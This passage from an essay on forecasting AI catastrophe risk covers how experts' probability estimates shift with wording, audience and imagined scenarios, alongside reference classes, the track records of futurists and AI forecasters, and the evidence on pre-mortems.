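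Even then, an effect of anonymity wouldn't prove that people were hiding what they believed. Zaller and Feldman discuss two 1986 polls of black Americans on President Reagan. In one, 37% approved of him. In the other, black interviewers told people they were taking part in a study of black Americans' attitudes, and 23% approved. Some people may have misreported their opinion to avoid embarrassment. Others may have been unsure and given more weight to considerations the interviewer brought to mind. The participant who gave 65% described something similar. After two conversations with people likely, in the participant's view, to dislike high figures, the participant noticed having unintentionally given unusually low ones.

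To separate these possibilities, a tester could ask experts to write down a private estimate, then give one for publication under their name. Experts who knowingly adjust their answers should give two different estimates. If the experts knew that a public estimate would follow, those whose belief really changes with the audience they imagine should already have been influenced when they wrote the private one.

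Bets would help too, because they make it expensive to say something you don't believe. They would have to be about events that leave the winner able to collect, such as whether AI agents cause a billion dollars of damage by the end of 2028. If two wordings of that question got different answers without a bet but the same answers with one, people had probably been adjusting or misreporting a belief they already had. If the answers still differed with a bet, it would be more likely that people had made up a belief when asked, or that their belief was a wide range rather than a single number.

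### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

A range shows how unsure an expert is but not why. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Whatever those two answers leave unaccounted for is ignorance.

His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star, two are blank, and the three unseen sides could be anything. A reasonable answer to "How likely is a star on the next roll?" is 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. For "How confident can you be, on the evidence, that a star will come up?" it is 1/6, because you know of only one star among six sides. For "How plausible is it that a star could come up?" it is 4/6, because four sides might have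 one.

An expert's answers can be written as three numbers that add up to 1. Plausibility is the evidence for the event plus the ignorance, or everything that the evidence against it hasn't ruled out. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for the event by the total evidence for and against. The table applies this to the die and to two imaginary experts who both put the chance of catastrophe at 25%:

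| | For | Against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
| Well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mostly ignorant expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

Two experts can both give a catastrophe a 25% chance of happening. One is well informed and has strong reasons to think it won't happen and weaker reasons to think it will, while the other knows almost nothing either way. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell these opinions apart, although more research might completely change the second and can't change the first much.

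The mostly ignorant expert is also likely to change their answer more than the well-informed expert when the wording changes. Suppose a new wording reminds each expert of one more reason against catastrophe, worth 0.004. The well-informed expert moves 0.004 from "for" to "against", and the probability falls from 25% to 24.6%. For the mostly ignorant expert, the 0.004 comes out of ignorance, so the evidence against rises to 0.007 and the probability falls from 25% to 0.001/0.008, or 12.5%.

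However, Lohn's way of converting three numbers into one is open to question, because it assumes that the unknown sides of the die resemble the known ones. Someone could instead give each unknown side an even chance of having a star, which makes the probability of rolling a star 5/12, or 42%. By that rule the well-informed expert still says 25%, but the mostly ignorant one says 49.9%. When an expert knows this little, the probability comes almost entirely from the assumption made about the unknowns.

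The distinction also matters when someone combines experts' opinions. Suppose two experts have looked at separate evidence and are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, both have found some reason to expect catastrophe and none to doubt it, and a standard rule gives a combined certainty of 32%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, the same rule gives about 4%.

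Lohn acknowledges that different rules for combining opinions can give different and sometimes paradoxical results. He also accepts that experts would still be guessing, and that they have had less practice with these questions than with probabilities. But the die example shows that a perfectly consistent person should give different answers to "How likely is it?" and "How certain are you that it will happen?" A tester who treated the two questions as equivalent would mistake this difference in meaning for a framing effect.

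### Whether decisions need a single number

Governments have to decide whether to regulate AI, and it may seem that they can't do this with a range of probabilities. Elga sharpens this objection with two bets on the same event, offered one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who accepts both is certain to gain $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both.

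A person with a precise credence will never refuse both bets, because Bet A is attractive below 60% and Bet B is attractive above 40%. But if someone's credence ranges from 10% to 80%, each bet is attractive at some credences in the range and not at others, so it seems reasonable to refuse each one. That person can end up turning down a guaranteed $5. They could avoid this by always using the middle of the range, 45%. But then they would have to place a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and they adopted a range because the evidence didn't support anything so exact.

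Philosophers have answered this in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some found a decision rule for imprecise credences that forbids refusing both bets. Elga acknowledged this in an erratum, though the rule has strange consequences in other cases. Others think refusing both can be legitimate. A third reply is that a belief can be imprecise even if nobody has found a good way to act on it.

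That last reply matters most for interpreting surveys. Elga argued about what perfectly rational people would believe. His argument concerns ideal betting, so it can't establish whether real experts have precise credences, which is a question about psychology.

A range is often enough for a decision. If a safeguard is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 1%, an expert whose credence runs from 2% to 20% can recommend it. If it is worth the cost only above 5%, someone has to choose a number within the range or apply a rule, such as preparing for the worst plausible case. The government should then know that the expert's evidence didn't settle the question and that it is making this choice itself.

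### Why a shift alone proves neither bias

Each of the five explanations could account for the researcher's move from 3% to 12% without any absurdity bias or fiction anchoring. Even if the September question mentioned killer robots, the shift would show only that the researcher was sensitive to something in it. The robots may have frightened the researcher into an answer that was too high, or they may have been a useful reminder of a real danger that the researcher overlooked in March because the question was so abstract. The shift is consistent with both possibilities, so which answer people consider mistaken will depend on how worried they already are about AI.

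The same ambiguity arises if mentioning robots lowered the estimate. The researcher might have dismissed the danger as ridiculous, which would be absurdity bias, or ruled out a robot war and forgotten the other routes to catastrophe, which would be fiction anchoring. Or the researcher might have taken the question to be about a robot war, which really is less likely than a catastrophe of any kind.

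### A controlled test of fictional cues

To show that fiction or strangeness is responsible, a tester has to change the vocabulary while holding fixed what happens in the event and why. The safest way is to give everyone the same definition and vary only its name. For example:

*By 2100, AI systems that people can no longer switch off have taken control of essential services, and more than one in ten people have died as a result. Some people call this event "a large-scale loss of control".*

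A second group would read the same definition with the name "a machine uprising", which recalls many films. A third would read it with a name that sounds just as strange but recalls no film, such as "the reign of the spreadsheets". Because the definition is identical, the name gives a careful reader no evidence about how likely the event is. The survey would introduce the name with "some people call this" so that experts don't take a silly name as a sign of what the survey's designers think.

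The control is a matched claim from another field. Everyone would also estimate the chance that a crop disease causes a famine that kills more than one in ten people by 2100. Half would read that some people call this "a large-scale harvest failure", and half that some call it "the killer blight". Before the survey, a separate panel should check that "killer blight" sounds about as dramatic as "machine uprising" but reminds few people of a film. If the dramatic names change both estimates equally, the cause is dramatic wording in general, not fiction about AI.

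The biases predict different patterns. All the medians in this table are invented:

| Name in the question | No bias | Absurdity bias | Fiction anchoring, upwards | Fiction anchoring, downwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale loss of control | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Machine uprising | 5% | 2% | 9% | 2% |
| Reign of the spreadsheets | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Large-scale harvest failure | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
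| Killer blight | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Absurdity bias should lower the estimate whenever the name sounds ridiculous, whether or not it recalls a film. Fiction anchoring should change the estimate only when the name recalls a story. A lower estimate for "machine uprising" could come from either bias, so the spreadsheets are needed to tell them apart.

Real results would be less tidy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "machine uprising" lowers the median AI estimate from 5% to 2%, and "killer blight" lowers the estimate for crop disease from 1% to 0.8%. In log-odds, the AI estimate falls by 0.95 and the crop estimate by 0.23. A dramatic name alone doesn't explain the difference of about 0.72, which corresponds to roughly halving the odds. The tester would then look at the group that read about spreadsheets. If their estimate also fell by about 0.95, that would support absurdity bias,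 and if it didn't fall at all, that would support fiction anchoring.

Besides comparing the medians and the spread of the answers, the tester should ask people afterwards how they imagined the event. If those who read "machine uprising" describe robot armies that weren't in the definition, they have misunderstood the question. This misunderstanding is still evidence for fiction anchoring, because they took a scenario from the event's name and failed to set it aside.

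The survey would have to be large. With 2,778 respondents, as many as the 2023 AI Impacts survey had, it would have a good chance of detecting a net difference of eight or nine percentage points in the share of people who answer 5% or more. Respondents should be anonymous and get the two topics in random order. Giving the same survey to plant scientists would also help, because AI researchers know more about AI than about crops, and people may be harder to sway on a subject they know well.

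A clear result would show that a fictional or ridiculous name changes experts' estimates when it shouldn't, but not that 5% is the right answer. Even the plain version could remind people of a film or sound absurd to a sceptic, so the test would tend to underestimate the effect of either bias.

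## Reference classes and forecasts that have resolved

Rewording a question can show that an expert's estimate is unstable, but not whether it is roughly right. Testing that requires evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as how often similar events happened in the past and how earlier forecasts turned out.

### The outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision-making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how much longer it would take, and the answers centred on two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox realised that about 40% of them had never finished, and he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years, and nobody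 ever used the book.

Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, uses this story to distinguish two ways of forecasting. The inside view starts from the details of the case, such as how many chapters the team has written. The outside view starts from a reference class, a set of past cases whose frequencies supply a first estimate, and then adjusts for how the new case differs. Kahneman admits that the outside view was accurate in his own case by luck. He claims only that it shows roughly where the answer lies if the forecaster chooses the class well. Fox had known about the other teams but hadn't connected them with his own forecast, which had been as hopeful as everyone else's. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, describe a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

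Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, turned the idea into a procedure for planners. They choose a class of past projects broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable. They work out how the outcomes in that class varied, then estimate where the new project would fall among them. Rail projects in Flyvbjerg's database cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, so a planner with a £100 million budget for a new line would start from about £145 million.

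Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the method may miss outcomes without precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Both problems apply to AI catastrophe, so a reference class can't support a forecast there as it does for railways, though it can still expose a weak reason for an estimate.

### Making an expert name the class

An expert who says that things like AI catastrophe never happen is appealing to a reference class without naming it. A tester can ask which past cases the expert has in mind, how many there were, how many came true, and whether that frequency supports the estimate. The tester can then ask whether the expert judges other cases in that class by the same standard.

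Suppose an expert puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million because predictions of doom always fail. A common rule estimates the chance of something that has never happened in *n* cases as 0.5/(*n* + 1). It comes from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which gives extra weight to chances near 0% and 100%. If the expert can list 100 failed predictions, the rule gives about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the expert's figure. It would take about 500,000 failed predictions for the rule to give one in a million.

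The class also includes predictions of doom from nuclear war and engineered diseases, so this expert should give those one in a million as well. If the expert gives nuclear war 1%, they must be relying on some difference between it and AI. The difference could be a good reason, such as that nuclear weapons already exist in large numbers. If the expert can only say that a machine takeover sounds sillier, that is good evidence of absurdity bias.

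Experts who are worried about AI should answer the same questions. Someone who argues that a more capable species wipes out the less capable ones around it should say what share of species humans have wiped out, and why AI would treat people the way humans treated mammoths rather than the way they treat sparrows.

### One risk, several starting points

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the chance that AI more capable than people causes human extinction. The table combines three of these classes, which cover the fifty years after such AI arrives, with two others:

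| Reference class | Starting estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Other threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | 0 to 0.056% |
| Failed predictions of doom, if there were 100 | 0.5% | Depends on the count |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Species that met a much more capable one | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Events that experts gave little or no chance | 15% | Not available |

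Changing the reference class from asteroids to displaced species raises the starting estimate more than a thousandfold, or by 7.2 in log-odds. The largest shift between the AI Impacts survey's three extinction questions was 0.75 in log-odds, so the choice of reference class can matter far more than the wording of a question.

The estimate also varies widely within a class. For displaced species, it depends on whether one counts the large animals that died out soon after humans arrived, all mammals, or island birds that met invasive predators. For inventions, it depends on how they are grouped, even though none has caused human extinction. The rule above gives Freitas-Groff's lowest figure, 0.61%, for 81 inventions and the highest, 6.33%, for about seven, so counting inventions one by one or grouping them into broad categories changes the estimate tenfold. The prior also affects the estimate.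 If every possible rate had been equally likely beforehand, 81 inventions would give 1.2%, twice the 0.61% above.

Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and some of the averages need checking. For existing AI systems, a class not included in the table above, the summary gives a geometric mean of 0.139% and a maximum of 0.104%, but a mean cannot exceed the maximum.

Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power is a well-known case of an expert rejecting a claim too soon. In September 1933 Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and a team in Chicago produced one in December 1942. Rutherford was right that the methods he knew used far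 more energy than they released, but he was wrong to rule out every future method because none was known yet.

A sceptic can answer that physicists also dismissed perpetual-motion machines, and nobody has built one. Nobody has counted all the claims that scientists called impossible, so we don't know how often such claims turn out to be true. The 15% in the table comes from Tetlock and mostly concerns politics and economics. AI catastrophe may not belong among the events that experts called impossible, since the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%. Rutherford's example is a caution for individual experts who put it at zero.

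### Why a record of no extinctions is weak evidence

Two of these classes seem reassuring because humanity has survived every previous threat, but any observer would find that record, however dangerous the threats had been. Suppose each of 81 threatening inventions had a 5% chance of ending humanity. Humanity would survive them all in only 1.6% of worlds, yet every historian in those worlds would find a perfect record, as would every historian in a world where the inventions were harmless. That record therefore doesn't help a historian tell which kind of world it is.

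A well-known objection to this argument is that a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen can reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though the prisoner could not have observed their own death. Similarly, our survival may be evidence that we live in the harmless world. Philosophers disagree about how strong that evidence is, so the record deserves somewhere between no weight and the full weight it appears to have.

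Some evidence avoids the problem because people would be around to see it whatever the outcome. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity leaves survivors to record it, so the record of such events is much less distorted than the record of extinctions. History is therefore more useful for the LEAP panel's question, which sets the threshold at one death in ten, than for questions about extinction. Fossils of other species also help. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which is better evidence of low natural risk than humanity's own 300,000 years of survival. But neither fossils nor past plagues include a case involving AI.

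### Choosing the class that suits you

Since the classes lead to such different answers, each side can pick the one it likes. Critics call this unproductive back-and-forth reference-class tennis. The post *Multitudinous outside views* gives the example of an epidemic, where the best comparison among past diseases became obvious only afterwards. To forecast the effects of AI, the post suggests, the economist Robin Hanson would use the class of supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment. AI no longer belongs to that class because it has since attracted so much investment.

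Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that extinction from AI has no usable reference class. They think animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that no forecast has a perfectly correct reference class and that forecasts of AI extinction differ from others in degree.

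This is a strong objection to using any row of the table as an estimate of the risk. It also removes a common argument for dismissing the risk. If no past case is similar enough to support an estimate of 5%, none can support one in a million either, so a sceptic can't cite the failure of past prophecies. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on the numbers, but they don't claim that the risk is tiny.

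People can make the choice of reference class less arbitrary by naming and weighting their classes before anyone looks up the frequencies. Someone who already knows which class gives a low figure could still pick it, so each side should also be able to add classes that the other must include. They can then report the full range of estimates instead of one average. Freitas-Groff's estimates for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4% depending on the method.

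That range is too wide to set a budget by, but it is still informative. Freitas-Groff notes that most of the classes don't support a chance of doom above 50%, and that people should worry more the more they rely on the comparison with displaced species. An expert who says 90% and one who says one in a million are both outside the range. Either could be right, but each needs an argument about AI itself strong enough to justify the estimate. Freitas-Groff also recommends treating the classes as a starting point, partly in answer to Yudkowsky's complaint that people invoke the outside view to end a conversation.

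The result also depends on what counts as catastrophe. From the same exercise, Freitas-Groff estimates that AI would end up controlling between 5% and 60% of the resources people now control. These comparisons include the share of wealth held by governments and companies, so control by AI need not mean disaster. But a survey only about extinction would miss AI control of resources, which is the more likely outcome based on these reference classes.

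### How past futurists did

Another reference class is long-range predictions about technology. If nearly all of them had failed, we would have reason to distrust any forecast about AI in 2100, hopeful or alarming. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked Arb Research to check the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted people who had thought hard about the future but were famous for something other than predicting it correctly.

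Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, describes the method. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and extracted every prediction it could find. It left out their fiction, so the results don't show whether novels are good forecasts. Scorers marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something people generally knew at the time, to 5, for a prediction with no trend to go on. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones. These are the results for predictions at least thirty years ahead:

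| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, without ambiguous ones | Correct among difficult ones (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky calls Asimov's forecasting record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad.

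Across the three writers, 25 of the 62 difficult predictions (40%) came true. Someone who gives every absurd-sounding claim a 1% chance does worse than someone who gives each a 50% chance once more than 15% come true, and 40% is well above that. But these were predictions that a well-informed writer believed and published, not a sample of everything that people found absurd. The scorers also knew the outcomes when they judged how difficult each prediction had been. Counting ambiguous predictions as failures would lower the share of all Asimov's predictions that came true from 44% to 35%.

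Other futurists did about as well or worse. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong, and his predictions about 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as they were right. About 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* were accurate. Luke Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident, because he reads them as 90% to 95% sure of their forecasts.

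Karnofsky, who argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, concludes that past futurists were overconfident but not clueless. The numbers support his conclusion, and they are a reason to lower the probability of a prediction from a futurist who sounds 95% sure to something like 45%, but not to zero. They are less useful for judging predictions of catastrophe, because most of these forecasts were about what technology could do, not whether it would kill people.

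### Forecasts about AI that have resolved

Better records exist from the last few years, in which people gave probabilities for precisely defined events. The 2022 XPT had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%.

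Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. These were the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

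If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so it is safer to treat them as one large surprise that the experts came closer to predicting.

The AI researchers' forecasts in the 2023 AI Impacts survey are harder to score because each one spreads its probability over many years. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". The combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 27 years, in about 2050.

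Early successes on a few tasks can't refute forecasts of this kind. If the yearly chance is constant, a 50% chance within 27 years means a 7% chance within three, and things with a 7% chance do happen. The survey covered 39 tasks, and a fair assessment would score the forecasts for all of them.

LEAP's forecasters have also underestimated progress over much shorter periods. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out, so the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between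 them.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model at the time could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

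### A group that forecast AI well

Not everyone underestimated AI. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. Their medians were mostly close:

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
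| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Three-quarters of these forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform humans at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The comparison with the XPT doesn't show that people worried about AI understand it better, because the AI Digest group forecast about one year ahead and the XPT's participants about three. The AI Digest survey also listed the current scores, and a new model, o3, raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time the group was answering. Within the group, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were no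 more accurate than those who expected this later.

The forecasters were also less accurate about AI's effects in the world than about benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. But they overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. A catastrophe would also be an effect in the world, so accuracy on benchmarks is only indirect evidence that someone can forecast one.

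### What the misses imply for risk estimates

The misses matter most to forecasters whose low estimates depended on slow progress. The LEAP panel's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Someone who accepted both figures and gave slow progress an 80% chance and rapid progress 20% would put the overall risk at 1.8%. If the surprises of 2025 and 2026 led them to reverse those odds, their estimate would rise to 4.2%, which is a substantial increase but still far below 50%.

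Low and high estimates differ mostly over other premises, such as whether AI systems' goals will conflict with people's and whether safeguards will hold. A gold medal in mathematics is hardly evidence about those. In the XPT, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, and superforecasters were about as accurate as experts overall. The superforecasters' large error about AI therefore weakens any of their low estimates of extinction risk that relied on AI staying incapable, but it doesn't discredit their low estimates in general.

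The misses also don't show absurdity bias. Forecasters underestimated AI's progress toward Olympiad gold, which may have sounded strange in 2022, but they also underestimated its progress on a multiple-choice exam, which did not. They were too optimistic about some other new technologies. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended existing trends. Neglect of trends explains the AI misses at least as well as a dislike of strange ideas does.

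Absurdity bias would also lead people to ignore the surprises, but the superforecasters didn't ignore them. In the XPT, they expected slower progress than the experts did. By spring 2026, their median date for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, their average forecast rose by 0.39 in nine months, while the experts' rose by 0.20. These are forecasts of capability and impact, so they don't show whether the superforecasters also raised their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

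A good record can also hide a large error about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Both are graded on the Brier score, a common measure based on squared errors. If they answer different questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first score better. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 1% when it is really one in a million could therefore have an excellent record.

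Narayanan and Kapoor call such overestimates undetectable, which is true of ordinary track records but not of tests designed for rare events. If a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, and 1% is right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. Researchers could run such a test with questions about lightning or industrial accidents to see whether someone tends to exaggerate small risks, although the habit might not carry over to AI.

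Other XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the result would favour the experts by nine to one on how soon such AI would arrive, but it would be almost no evidence about whether people can control it.

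## Pre-mortems and the effect of imagining failure

When past cases give little guidance, people assessing a risk can try a pre-mortem, in which they assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. It may help experts who would otherwise dismiss a catastrophe because it sounds absurd, but it can also make the catastrophe seem more likely than it is.

### How the exercise works

The psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, sets out these steps:

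1. The team learns the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. In the instructions from Klein (2003), in *The Pre-Mortem*, the leader pretends to see the disaster in a crystal ball that doesn't show what caused it.
3. For a few minutes, everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally be too tactful to mention.
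4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason at a time until the list is complete.
5. The manager goes through the list afterwards and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein describes a team that was adapting algorithms for military planners. One member, who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting, said in the pre-mortem that the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster version, which they had been reluctant to mention.

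Klein designed the pre-mortem for people who keep quiet about their doubts, but absurdity bias can stop people from having doubts at all. In an ordinary meeting, someone who suggests that an AI system might cause a disaster first has to persuade colleagues that the idea isn't ridiculous, and those who aren't persuaded may never look for a way it could happen. In a pre-mortem, the leader announces that the disaster has already happened, so participants can explain it without first defending its plausibility. A sceptic who starts looking for causes may find some that aren't absurd. This is an inference from how the exercise works, since the main experiments on pre-mortems measured other things.

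### What the experiments measured

Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". He took the figure from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in the study who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. At that rate, a team that would have listed ten reasons might list thirteen. Mitchell and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra three could be worthless, and the study doesn't support Klein's word "correctly".

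Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, compared the pre-mortem with other ways of criticising a plan. They divided 178 university students between five conditions and had them assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed lowered the students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group.

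These results measure how confident the students felt, not whether the plan would have worked. Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who start out too confident, as most people with a plan probably do. But a pre-mortem could make an expert who already thinks an AI catastrophe is likely more alarmed for no good reason.

A smaller experiment by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, included a group that imagined success. Its 53 students considered a university's plan to make everyone change their email password within five days of a possible security breach. Imagining complete failure lowered their confidence compared with an unrelated task, while imagining complete success made no significant difference. With about 18 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

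There is better evidence that pre-mortems help people find problems. Collins describes a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, worked on a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Some teams brainstormed and others did a pre-mortem. Judges who didn't know which method a team had used found that the pre-mortem teams identified significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible. The scenario came from a real project, and the pre-mortem teams were also better at spotting potentially catastrophic problems that people had missed at the time. This compares the method with real events, but for only one project and about twenty teams.

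Field experience also suggests that pre-mortems help. Project teams at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, used them for almost eight years. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run such facilities, reviewed 39 of these pre-mortems and reported that the technique had greatly improved the teams' ability to identify risks.

Finding a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, studied ten teams near the start of a year-long project. On average, each team thought of 17.8 reasons why its game might fail. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams simplified their designs.

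People doing a pre-mortem may also overlook causes they could control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The pre-mortem made them less confident, especially compared with imagining success, but they blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. The staff of an AI company might similarly blame an imagined catastrophe on a reckless competitor and overlook flaws in their own testing, so including people from outside the company would help.

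### Why explaining a failure makes it seem more likely

Becoming less confident that a plan will succeed means giving its failure a higher probability. Veinott and colleagues treat this change as a benefit, but other psychologists have studied much the same effect as a bias.

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. Having some students also explain the result made no further difference. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for a champion college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but didn't change their predictions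 of the team's record.

Koehler's review of experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), concludes that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Koehler argues that they temporarily assume it is true and judge how well it fits the evidence, while neglecting the alternatives. If so, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will have this effect, including a pre-mortem. Assuming that a catastrophe has happened can help a sceptic get past its strangeness, but it may also lead the sceptic to overestimate its probability. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) note that merely specifying a future event makes it seem more likely, so even an ordinary survey question about extinction may have some of this effect.

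Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, measured the size of the effect and tested a remedy. They gave 115 baseball enthusiasts the same information about the seven teams competing for a division title in 1993. Everyone estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would win it, but most people first had to imagine that the Expos had won and explain why. Some of them then did the same for a second team:

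| What people explained before estimating | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
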